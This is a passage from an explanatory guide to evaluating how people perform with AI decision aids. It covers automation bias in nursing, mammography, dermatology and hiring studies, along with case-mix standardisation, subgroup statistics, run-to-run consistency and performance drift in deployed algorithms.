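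The nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths, so a team that used the better judgment on each case would have done well. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm struggled, but nurses who saw misleading predictions on these routine cases misjudged them. Further analyses suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers concluded that the nurses had neither stopped trying nor deliberately left the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling nurses to be more careful would not solve the problem, and the display would have to make bad predictions easier to recognise.

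Ten cases are a small sample of the ways an algorithm can fail. When the predictions range from strong to poor, only a few cases can be at each extreme, so one unusual patient could affect the result. More participants would make the estimates for these ten patients more precise but reveal little about other patients. The results also don't show how often misleading predictions occur, so we can't tell from them whether the tool would do more good than harm on a ward.

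Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, taking part through a course activity. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, but only 12 participants were licensed nurses, too few for a precise estimate for nurses alone. Nurses on a ward can also examine the patient or ask a colleague, so the exact percentages may not apply to them. The study is still good evidence that the same display can help on some cases and do serious harm on others.

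Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against simply patching the failures that a test reveals. Other failures will remain, and a patch can introduce new ones, so they recommend designing the system to help people recognise and recover from mistakes that nobody anticipated.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

An earlier experiment found a similar effect in qualified doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

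| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have offered some protection, although RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists only five very experienced radiologists. The results of the three experience groups look almost the same when the AI's suggestion was right, so a study with an excellent AI would not have shown the difference.

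The run of ten correct suggestions resembles what happens when a new tool works well in its first weeks. It probably also made the radiologists more willing to accept later mistakes, but every radiologist saw the same run, so the experiment can't show by how much. The radiologists also had the AI's help on every mammogram, so there are no unaided readings to show how much of the fall came from the wrong suggestions and how much from the difficulty of those 12 cases.

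The eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, in which sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI missed, does include that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers examined the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*.

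The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged when they used the AI, compared with 21% without it. One possible reason is that low scores reassured them, since the tool marked every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI and only two did with it.

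The order of the rounds could also explain these results. If the readers had simply become less inclined to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data fit the idea that readers searched less when the AI showed nothing, since they fixated less often on the cancers it missed, but the change was small (0.44 times per second compared with 0.47). A future study could settle this by having half the readers start with the AI. Whatever the cause, pooling the AI's missed cancers with its false alarms would have hidden two opposite results, so evaluators should report the two kinds of error separately.

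Sánchez reviewed this evidence and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. Both test sets also contained unusually many AI errors, which may have made readers more or less vigilant.

### Better AI and lower effort

An evaluator can also vary how often the AI is right overall, which affects how much people expect to gain from checking it. Dell'Acqua did this with the 181 recruiters. One group had an AI that was always right, one had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one had an AI that was right about 75%, and one had no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was.

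The recruiters had to decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters first assessed four CVs without AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the next 32 CVs, for which they got no feedback. The software recorded how long recruiters spent on each CV and how many sections they clicked to open, which gave two measures of effort that did not rely on self-reports.

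Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time and were more accurate than those with the 85% AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When Dell'Acqua scored decisions simply as right or wrong, recruiters with the 75% AI were still more accurate, but the difference was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Some of the gap on the ten-point scale may therefore reflect confidence rather than worse choices by recruiters with the 85% AI.

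Both imperfect AIs improved accuracy compared with having no AI. In a popular account in Big Think, Ethan Mollick reports the opposite for the high-quality AI, writing that its users made worse decisions than recruiters who had none. The experiment supports the narrower claim that some of the benefit of a more accurate AI can disappear because people check less.

Dell'Acqua's economic model shows how this could happen even if recruiters behave rationally. Each candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. If half the candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

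*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) / (*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1))

where *a* measures the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the score is useless, and as *a* grows the score becomes a perfect guide. Checking a candidate always reveals the truth but costs *C*, where a right decision is worth 1. The recruiter therefore checks only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the AI. With *C* = 0.1, the model gives these results:

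| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (*a* = 1) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% (*a* = 2) | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% (*a* = 3) | 41% | 1.6% |
| 93.75% (*a* = 4) | 20% | 1.1% |

Errors are most common when the AI is mediocre. They are rare with a useless AI, because the recruiter checks everyone, and with an excellent one, because it needs little checking. The exact numbers depend on *C* and on the unrealistic assumption that checking never fails.

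The model does not imply that an organisation should buy a worse AI, because the recruiter is better off with the more accurate one. Per 1,000 candidates, moving from the 75% AI to the 87.5% AI adds about 6 wrong decisions but saves 394 checks. If the effort of each check is valued at 0.1 right decisions, the saved checks are worth about 39 right decisions. A hospital might judge this trade-off differently if its staff save the effort but its patients suffer from the errors. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests changing the interface instead, for example by prompting people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation.

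The recruiters may have checked less because they saw less to gain, while Morey, Rayo and Woods think their nurses tried but could not recognise a bad prediction. Higher pay for accuracy might therefore help the recruiters but not the nurses. An evaluator can look for this difference by recording effort, such as time spent and information opened, alongside accuracy. If people study a case closely and still follow a wrong output, lack of effort is probably not the main problem.

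People may also adjust too little to the error rate they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue would have paid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents, compared with 6 cents in the actual bids. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may have had reasons to expect different results. The bids also measure whether people choose to use an AI, not whether they notice its errors.

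### When the AI gets worse during use

A person who has learned to rely on a good AI may keep doing so after its quality falls. Liu's *Resilience Stress Test* measures how much performance people lose when this happens and how much they regain. The evaluator chooses the performance to protect, such as accuracy, and measures it before the change. This is the baseline, *q*₀. The evaluator then lowers the AI's quality by a known amount, measures performance *q* in each later block of trials, and divides it by the baseline:

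*p* = *q* / *q*₀

A value of 1 means that people perform as well as before. Two formulas then summarise the damage over *K* blocks:

depth of loss: *D* = 1 − (lowest *p*)

accumulated loss: *L* = (sum of 1 − *p* over all blocks) / *K*

Blocks in which people do better than the baseline count as zero loss. Liu reports the accumulated loss as *FR* = 1 − *L*, so a higher number means people kept more of their original performance. The accumulated loss matters because a short drop and a long one can be equally deep. *Recovery* is the first lasting return to a chosen fraction of the baseline, such as 90%.

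Liu applied these formulas to an existing chess experiment. In each of 30 trials, players chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. In one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. The share of good final moves was 69.6% in trials 11–20, 20.8% in trials 21–25 and 32.8% in trials 26–30.

| Trials | Good final moves (*q*) | Relative to baseline (*p*) | Loss (1 − *p*) |
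|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | .696 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–25 | .208 | .299 | .701 |
| 26–30 | .328 | .471 | .529 |

The depth of loss is .701. The accumulated loss is (.701 + .529) / 2 = .615, so *FR* is .385, with a 95% confidence interval from .322 to .455. Players improved somewhat in the last five trials but did not reach .626, the score needed for recovery to 90% of the baseline. Of the 48 players with a high enough baseline for individual scores, about 8% reached 90% of their own baseline. Ten trials after the change are too few to show whether the others would eventually have done so.

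The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse after trial 20. This makes it unlikely that harder positions or tiredness caused the collapse.

The result is still easy to misread because the baseline of .696 already included help from a good AI. Suppose a player chooses a good move 35% of the time alone. If this player noticed the change at once and ignored all later advice, performance would fall from .696 to .35 and *FR* would be about .50, although the player had only lost the good AI's help and the bad advice had done no harm. An evaluator should therefore also compare each block with the person's unaided score, since only a fall below that score shows damage from following bad advice.

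Many systems make occasional errors rather than getting worse all at once. For these, Liu looks only at cases with wrong advice and records the share of people's first judgments that are right (*B*⁻), the share of their final judgments that are right (*CP*⁻), and the change between them:

Δ⁻ = *CP*⁻ − *B*⁻

Liu calculated these for two studies in which each person made 24 judgments, five of them with wrong advice. In one, 244 participants without special expertise judged art. The other had 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology.

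| Study | First judgments right (*B*⁻) | Final judgments right (*CP*⁻) | Change (Δ⁻) | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 points | 31% | 67% |
| Dermatology | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points | 10% | 85% |

The dermatology participants did better than the art participants when the AI was wrong, but they may simply have been less willing to change their minds. When the AI was right, they corrected only 10% of their own errors, compared with 31% in the art study. The tasks and the people differed too much between the studies to conclude more. Within the art study, people who did better on wrong advice also tended to do worse on right advice (a correlation of −0.42).

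Training people to judge their own ability may not help them when the AI is wrong. Liu also reanalysed the data from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), in which some of the 249 participants took a tutorial between two sets of logic problems. Among those who had misjudged their performance, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But when the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed final accuracy by an estimated −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −8.9 to +6.0. An organisation that introduces such training should test whether it helps people handle wrong outputs before counting it as a safeguard.

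Five wrong-advice cases per person are enough to compare large groups but not to grade individuals, because each case moves a person's score by 20 percentage points. RSR is even less stable because it counts only the cases where the person's first judgment was right, about half of the five in these two studies.

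## Testing across different users, sites and kinds of case

A hospital that tests an AI with its own senior radiologists learns little about how well trainees elsewhere would perform with it. An evaluator therefore compares the person alone, the AI alone and the two together under several of the conditions in which people will use the AI, and reports the results for each condition.

### Choosing the conditions

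| Condition | Why results may differ | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| User experience | Beginners know less, so they have less to judge the AI's output by | Give beginners and experts the same cases |
| Site and equipment | Another scanner may produce images unlike the ones the AI learned from | Use cases from several sites, including one whose data the developer never had |
| Patient or customer group | The same disease can look different on light and dark skin | Include enough cases from each group |
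| Case difficulty | The person and the AI may both fail on unusual cases | Have experts rate difficulty before they see the AI's output |
| Workload | A hurried reviewer has less time to check | Vary the number of cases per hour |

Nobody can test every combination of user, site and case. Three levels of experience, three sites, two patient groups, two levels of difficulty and two workloads make 72 combinations, so 1,000 cases would leave about 14 for each. Evaluators have to pick the few conditions where they have reason to expect a difference, or where a failure would do the most harm.

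Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, chose 364 images of 46 diseases with a nearly even spread of skin tones, because medical textbooks and AI training data contain too few images of dark skin. They recruited dermatologists and primary care physicians, and randomly gave each participant an AI that was right on either 47% or 84% of images. An ordinary sample of patients from one clinic could easily have included too few people with dark skin to reveal a difference.

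Within each condition, the evaluator should draw cases at random. Cases that someone has complained about give a biased picture, although they are convenient because people have already reviewed them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* with 68,371 user-rated chatbot responses. When they sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, their estimates of average satisfaction were wrong, and larger samples did not reduce the error.

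### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a radiologist working with an AI is right on 94% of common cases and 74% of rare ones. If 10% of cases are rare, the overall accuracy is

0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 74% = 92%

Then other hospitals start to refer their difficult patients, and 30% of cases are rare:

0.70 × 94% + 0.30 × 74% = 88%

The radiologist and the AI perform exactly as well as before on each kind of case, but a manager who saw only the fall from 92% to 88% might conclude that the radiologist had become complacent or that the AI had drifted.

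Standardising the mix separates a change in cases from a change in performance. The evaluator chooses one reference mix, such as 10% rare cases, and applies it to every period:

standardised accuracy = sum over kinds of case of (reference share × accuracy on that kind)

| Period | Rare cases | Accuracy on common cases | Accuracy on rare cases | Overall accuracy | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
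| First year | 10% | 94% | 74% | 92% | 92% |
| Harder mix, same performance | 30% | 94% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Easier mix, worse performance | 5% | 93% | 73% | 92% | 91% |

In the last row, the radiologist and the AI have become slightly worse on both kinds of case, but an easier mix of cases keeps the overall figure at 92%. The same method can be used to compare two hospitals, or two groups of users who see different patients.

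The evaluator should report the unstandardised figure too, because 12% of patients in the second row do get a wrong result. Standardising adjusts only for recorded differences. If the rare cases become harder, the standardised figure will fall even though the radiologist is as skilled as before. Standardising also assumes that the mix of cases doesn't affect how well people do on each kind. That may be false, since the students who sorted blood cells for Epping and colleagues missed a larger share of cancerous cells when these were rarer.

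### Which users benefit

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies in 335 patients whose doctors used an AI that highlights suspicious areas with those in 356 earlier patients whose doctors had no AI. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. Differences in case mix complicate the comparison.

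| Colonoscopies the doctor had done | ADR without AI | ADR with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 (trainees) | 21.5% (11.3–31.8) | 42.9% (28.5–57.2) | +21.4 points |
| 500 to 1,000 (intermediates) | 36.8% (27.9–45.6) | 41.3% (33.5–49.0) | +4.5 points |
| Over 2,000 (experts) | 33.3% (26.3–40.4) | 39.8% (30.9–48.8) | +6.5 points |

Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI could let trainees match experts early in their training. The trainees' gain is statistically significant, but this does not show that they gained more than the experts. The published intervals imply that the trainees' gain was about 15 points larger, with an interval from roughly −6 to +36, which includes zero. The groups also saw different patients. In the AI period, experts did 27 of the 51 planned polyp removals but 24 of the 74 screening examinations. A fairer test would assign patients to doctors at random,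 or at least standardise the reasons for the examination.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group of users in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They asked 140 radiologists to estimate the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI, and measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, the average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who benefited most and rose by 1.3 points for the one whose error increased most. Without AI, errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

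The larger benefit that weaker radiologists first seemed to get from AI was a statistical artefact. The benefit is the unaided error minus the error with AI, so a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases appears both weaker and more helped by the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the association across all findings was no longer significant. An organisation that used a single test to decide which staff should get AI could easily make the same mistake.

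The radiologists were all qualified specialists. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested people whose training varied much more. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it.

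Some participants also read a language model's explanation of the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points on images the AI had right and fell by 21.1 points on those it had wrong. For participants who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. On this mix of images, the explanations produced the larger average gain (7.7 points compared with 4.8). But if the effects stayed the same at a site where the AI was right on only 61% of images, the accuracy of people who read the explanations would not improve on average.

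In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each photograph. AI raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis from 11.5% to 33%, and wrong AI answers hardly changed their accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the clinicians caught the AI's errors. The small effect of wrong answers is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because physicians who were right on only 11.5% of images without AI had few right answers to lose. Accepting every wrong answer would have lowered their accuracy on those images by only about 12 points, if those images were as hard as the rest.

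Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a better comparison. Students were an estimated 6.7 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 13.0) more likely than physicians to correctly diagnose only the images the AI got right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as greater deference to the AI. It could also mean that the students could not diagnose the other two or three images, whatever the AI suggested. Physicians showed this pattern more often when they saw the AI's answer and explanation before judging the images themselves.

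Studies conflict on whether AI narrows the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. AI reduced the gap from 3.3 to 1.7 points for the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians, but the intervals are wide enough that the gaps may not have changed. Groh and colleagues found that AI made primary care physicians more accurate overall but widened their gap. Xu and colleagues suggest that a more accurate AI narrows the gap and a mediocre one widens it. Both teams had designed their AI to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so an evaluator can't assume that a fair AI will produce fair decisions. Few studies measure the gap even for doctors without AI. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found 16 that compared accuracy between skin tones.

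Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students, who were near the start of their training, to answer 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a plausible but misleading one. According to Solan (2026), in *Study*, the students were right on 21% of questions with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. The harm varied by question. Where the misleading explanation was most persuasive, 82% of students who saw it chose the answer it promoted, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation. Where it was less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%.

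An accuracy of 21% is about what guessing would produce on five-option questions, so these students may have had little knowledge to check the explanations against. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, also note that the students worked without supervision in an artificial test. Correct explanations can help students. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) with 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

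Teng and colleagues had no experienced group, so their trial can't show whether experience protects people. Other studies disagree with each other. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the least experienced physicians gained most from simulated AI advice about ear infections, and wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers. Perhaps large differences in training matter but a few more years of practice don't, which would also fit Yu and colleagues' results. Until someone finds a reliable predictor, an organisation needs to test its own users.

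### Reporting the results

For each condition, the evaluator should report the number of cases and the score in each arm, with its interval. If the 92% in the first year came from 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, the 95% intervals would be about 92% to 96% for common cases and 65% to 83% for rare ones. Narrowing the interval for rare cases to 4 points either side would take about 460 rare cases. The evaluator can include extra rare cases in the test and then use the standardisation formula to give them their normal weight.

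The report should name the worst condition and say whether its accuracy is acceptable. The AI may still help there, even if accuracy is low. If radiologists are right on 60% of rare cases alone and 74% with the AI, rare cases could be both the worst condition and the one where the AI helps most. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, make the same distinction for medicine, where patients at high risk need not respond differently to a treatment.

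Readers also need to know how much users differ. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* gives separate results for three inexperienced doctors, who detected 1.9, 3.5 and 5.7 percentage points more of the fractures with AI. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* (Claassen, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) also reports separate results for the three doctors who do colonoscopies at a rural American hospital. Their adenoma detection rates rose by 2.1, 6.8 and 9.0 points after the hospital introduced AI. Growing experience could explain part of the rise, since the study compared earlier patients with later ones.

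Equally good users will get somewhat different scores by chance. If ten users are each right on 90% of cases in the long run, and each sees 50 cases, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 13 percentage points. The three doctors' gains at the rural hospital may also have differed only by chance (p is about 0.24 in a standard test on the published counts).

### False alarms and small groups

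Statisticians object that anyone who looks at enough small groups will find one that seems to do badly. Bi and colleagues describe small groups as "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance". If an evaluator tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% threshold and none of them truly differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Yu and colleagues, for example, tested whether each of three characteristics predicted the benefit for each of 15 findings, which makes 45 comparisons. About two should fall below the 5% threshold by chance. In the only one that did, experience with AI tools seemed to predict the benefit for fluid in the lungs (p = 0.009), but this result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of findings.

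The main remedy is to name a few important groups before seeing the results and explain why each is expected to differ. The evaluator can still search the data for other groups, but should label these findings as exploratory and test the important ones on new cases. Otherwise, cases that went badly by chance both draw attention to a group and count as evidence that the system does worse there.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real problems easier to miss. With 20 groups, the simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 20, so accuracy in a small group may have to fall very far before the result counts as significant. Where errors could kill someone, an evaluator should not be reassured by a non-significant result. If the hospital needs at least 80% accuracy, an interval from 65% to 83% is a reason to collect more cases.

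Partial pooling offers a way to estimate small groups without taking every extreme result at face value. It draws each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and draws it further when the group has less data:

pooled estimate = γ × group's own result + (1 − γ) × overall mean

γ = σ² / (σ² + *d*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies, and *d* is the variance that chance adds to the group's own result. Suppose the overall accuracy is 90% and σ is 3 percentage points. Two sites both score 80%, but one tested 25 cases and the other 400. If the evaluator calculates *d* from the overall accuracy, the small site's *d* is 0.9 × 0.1 / 25 = 0.0036, or 36 squared percentage points. Its γ is then 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2.

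| Site | Own result | γ | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cases | 80% (68–92%) | 0.2 | 88% (83–93%) |
| 400 cases | 80% (77–83%) | 0.8 | 82% (79–85%) |

The small site's result could easily be bad luck, so it moves most of the way to the mean, while the large site's result barely moves because it is much harder to explain by chance.

This can let evaluators use data from small groups that they would otherwise discard. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators often exclude such groups or merge them into an "other" category, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to organisations that each test the same AI on their own data and can improve their estimates by sharing results. A small clinic, for example, could use larger hospitals'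 results to improve its own estimates.

But pulling each group's estimate towards a common mean may add little by itself. When Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, this step alone barely improved on separate estimates. Most of the improvement came from other information, such as how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. With the chatbot ratings, they added an AI judge's scores and details of each conversation. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7.

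Partial pooling can also hide the failure an evaluator is looking for. If the small site's true accuracy is 80%, its pooled interval of 83% to 93% excludes it, because the method assumes that sites rarely differ that much. *Model-based metrics* (2021), an earlier paper on these methods, says that "there is no substitute for better data". The evaluator should publish the site's own result beside the pooled one, and test more cases there before attributing the 80% to chance.

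## Checking whether the AI itself behaves the same from run to run and month to month

Suppose a hospital's radiologists and their AI were right on 96% of scans last year and 94% this year. In the earlier worked example, the AI was right on 90% of cases and the radiologists caught 60% of its errors, which gave 96%. The fall to 94% could mean that the AI is now right on only 85% of cases and the radiologists still catch 60% of its errors, or that the AI is as accurate as before and the radiologists now catch only 40%. Unless the hospital knows which one changed, it could waste money retraining its radiologists or replacing the software.

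To tell these apart, an evaluator has to test the AI by itself, more than once. Its answers can vary between two runs on the same day, drift over months while the software stays the same, or change when the developer updates it.

### Repeated runs

Many AI systems, including most language models, can give different answers to the same question. Evaluators measure this with *pass^k*, the chance that the AI succeeds on all *k* tries at a task. If the tries are independent and *p* is the chance of success on one try at a given task, then

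pass^k = average of *p*^k over all tasks

Two AIs with the same accuracy can differ greatly on this measure:

| AI | Right on one try | Right on all eight tries | Right at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Always right on 90% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the AI always fails on the same tasks, a reviewer may learn to recognise them, and an organisation can give them to a person instead. If it fails at random, the reviewer can't learn where to look and has to check every output equally carefully. But random errors are easier to reduce automatically. On yes-or-no questions, running the AI three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 90% to 97%. This doesn't help if the AI always fails on the same tasks, because all three runs give the same wrong answer.

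Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the AI get the same result each time? | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reword instructions, change data formats, make tools fail |
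| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Ask it to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a language model judge the record of its actions |

Their measure of outcome consistency is

*C* = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

where *p* is the share of runs in which the AI succeeded on the task. A task counts as 1 if the AI always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the table of two AIs, the one that always fails on the same tasks scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores 0.64. With few runs, chance inflates the score. An AI that succeeded by coin flip would average 0.2 over five runs, so evaluators should compare only scores from the same number of runs.

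Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

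Newer models were also better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. A reviewer who uses the AI's confidence to decide what to check needs that confidence to be lower on the failed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that moderate reliability may be enough for an AI assistant because a person reviews its output, but this is true only if the person catches the errors.

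Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on much simpler tasks. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. To estimate pass^4 for a question, the researchers calculated the share of possible sets of four answers in which all four were right. If five of the six answers are right, this is true of 5 of the 15 possible sets, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

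The main score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the main score. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

When the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got a question wrong, it almost always got it wrong on every try. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and its pass^4 on individual questions (the share it got right on all four tries) was 97.5%. With reasoning effort set lower, the figures were 94.9% and 90.7%, so changing a setting can make the same model less consistent.

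Repeatable errors can still be hard for a reviewer to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four variants, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. A user who sees the AI miscount one set of mugs therefore can't conclude that it will miscount the next. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same variant, so a second AI may be a poor check on the first.

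Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so their scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. They also didn't test people's consistency. People answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time on a single try. The results suggest that models' consistency on simple questions is improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the 16-answer measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. Rabanser and colleagues found slow progress, but they tested older models on longer tasks with many more opportunities to fail, so the two findings don't conflict.

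Whether users can learn the pattern of an AI's errors may matter more than how strange the pattern looks. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen an AI fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents to use it, and people who had seen it fail on hard ones bid an average of 25 cents. The difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that people may accept unusual errors if they can clearly see where the AI fails, but they have not yet tested this.

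### Change over months and years

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to score more than 5 million veterans by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to calculate the scores for 2016 to 2020. They counted veterans in the top tenth of scores as high-risk.

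| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went to hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of those veterans whom the algorithm had flagged | 48% | 48% |
| High-risk flags that were right | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| All classifications that were right | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The algorithm flagged fewer of the veterans who went on to have one of these outcomes, but it also flagged fewer of those who did not, so its overall accuracy stayed the same.

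The flags became less reliable mainly because the outcomes became rarer. The algorithm always flags a tenth of veterans, so when fewer of them go to hospital or die, more of the flags are wrong. If it had found the same share of the outcomes in 2020 as in 2016, 14.4% of its flags would have been right, close to the actual figure. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. Most changes in the input data came with the COVID-19 pandemic, including changes in telehealth use, office visits and hospital admissions.

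A clinician who dismissed more flags in 2020 than in 2016 could have been responding sensibly to this drift. An evaluator who measured only how often clinicians followed the flags might wrongly conclude that their judgment had declined.

Changes in how a hospital works can affect an AI's performance more than changes in the hospital's patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in clinical use at a large healthcare organisation that did not change the models. Declines in performance were more strongly associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patient population. For instance, if a hospital starts doing a blood test later in the day, the AI may have to make its prediction without the result.

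The systems' calibration often declined before their discrimination did. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Discrimination is its ability to give higher scores to patients who have the outcome than to those who don't. If a score of 20% comes to mean a real risk of 10%, a doctor who treats everyone above 20% will treat too many people, even though the AI still ranks patients as well as before. An evaluator should therefore check both. Kopanitsa's study covers only four systems and can't prove that the changes in workflow caused the decline.

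Not every AI gets much worse over time. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports that a model for predicting deaths after surgery performed well in live use, though slightly worse than in development. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes decline as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this does not predict how many pathology tools will get worse.

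### When acting on a prediction changes the data

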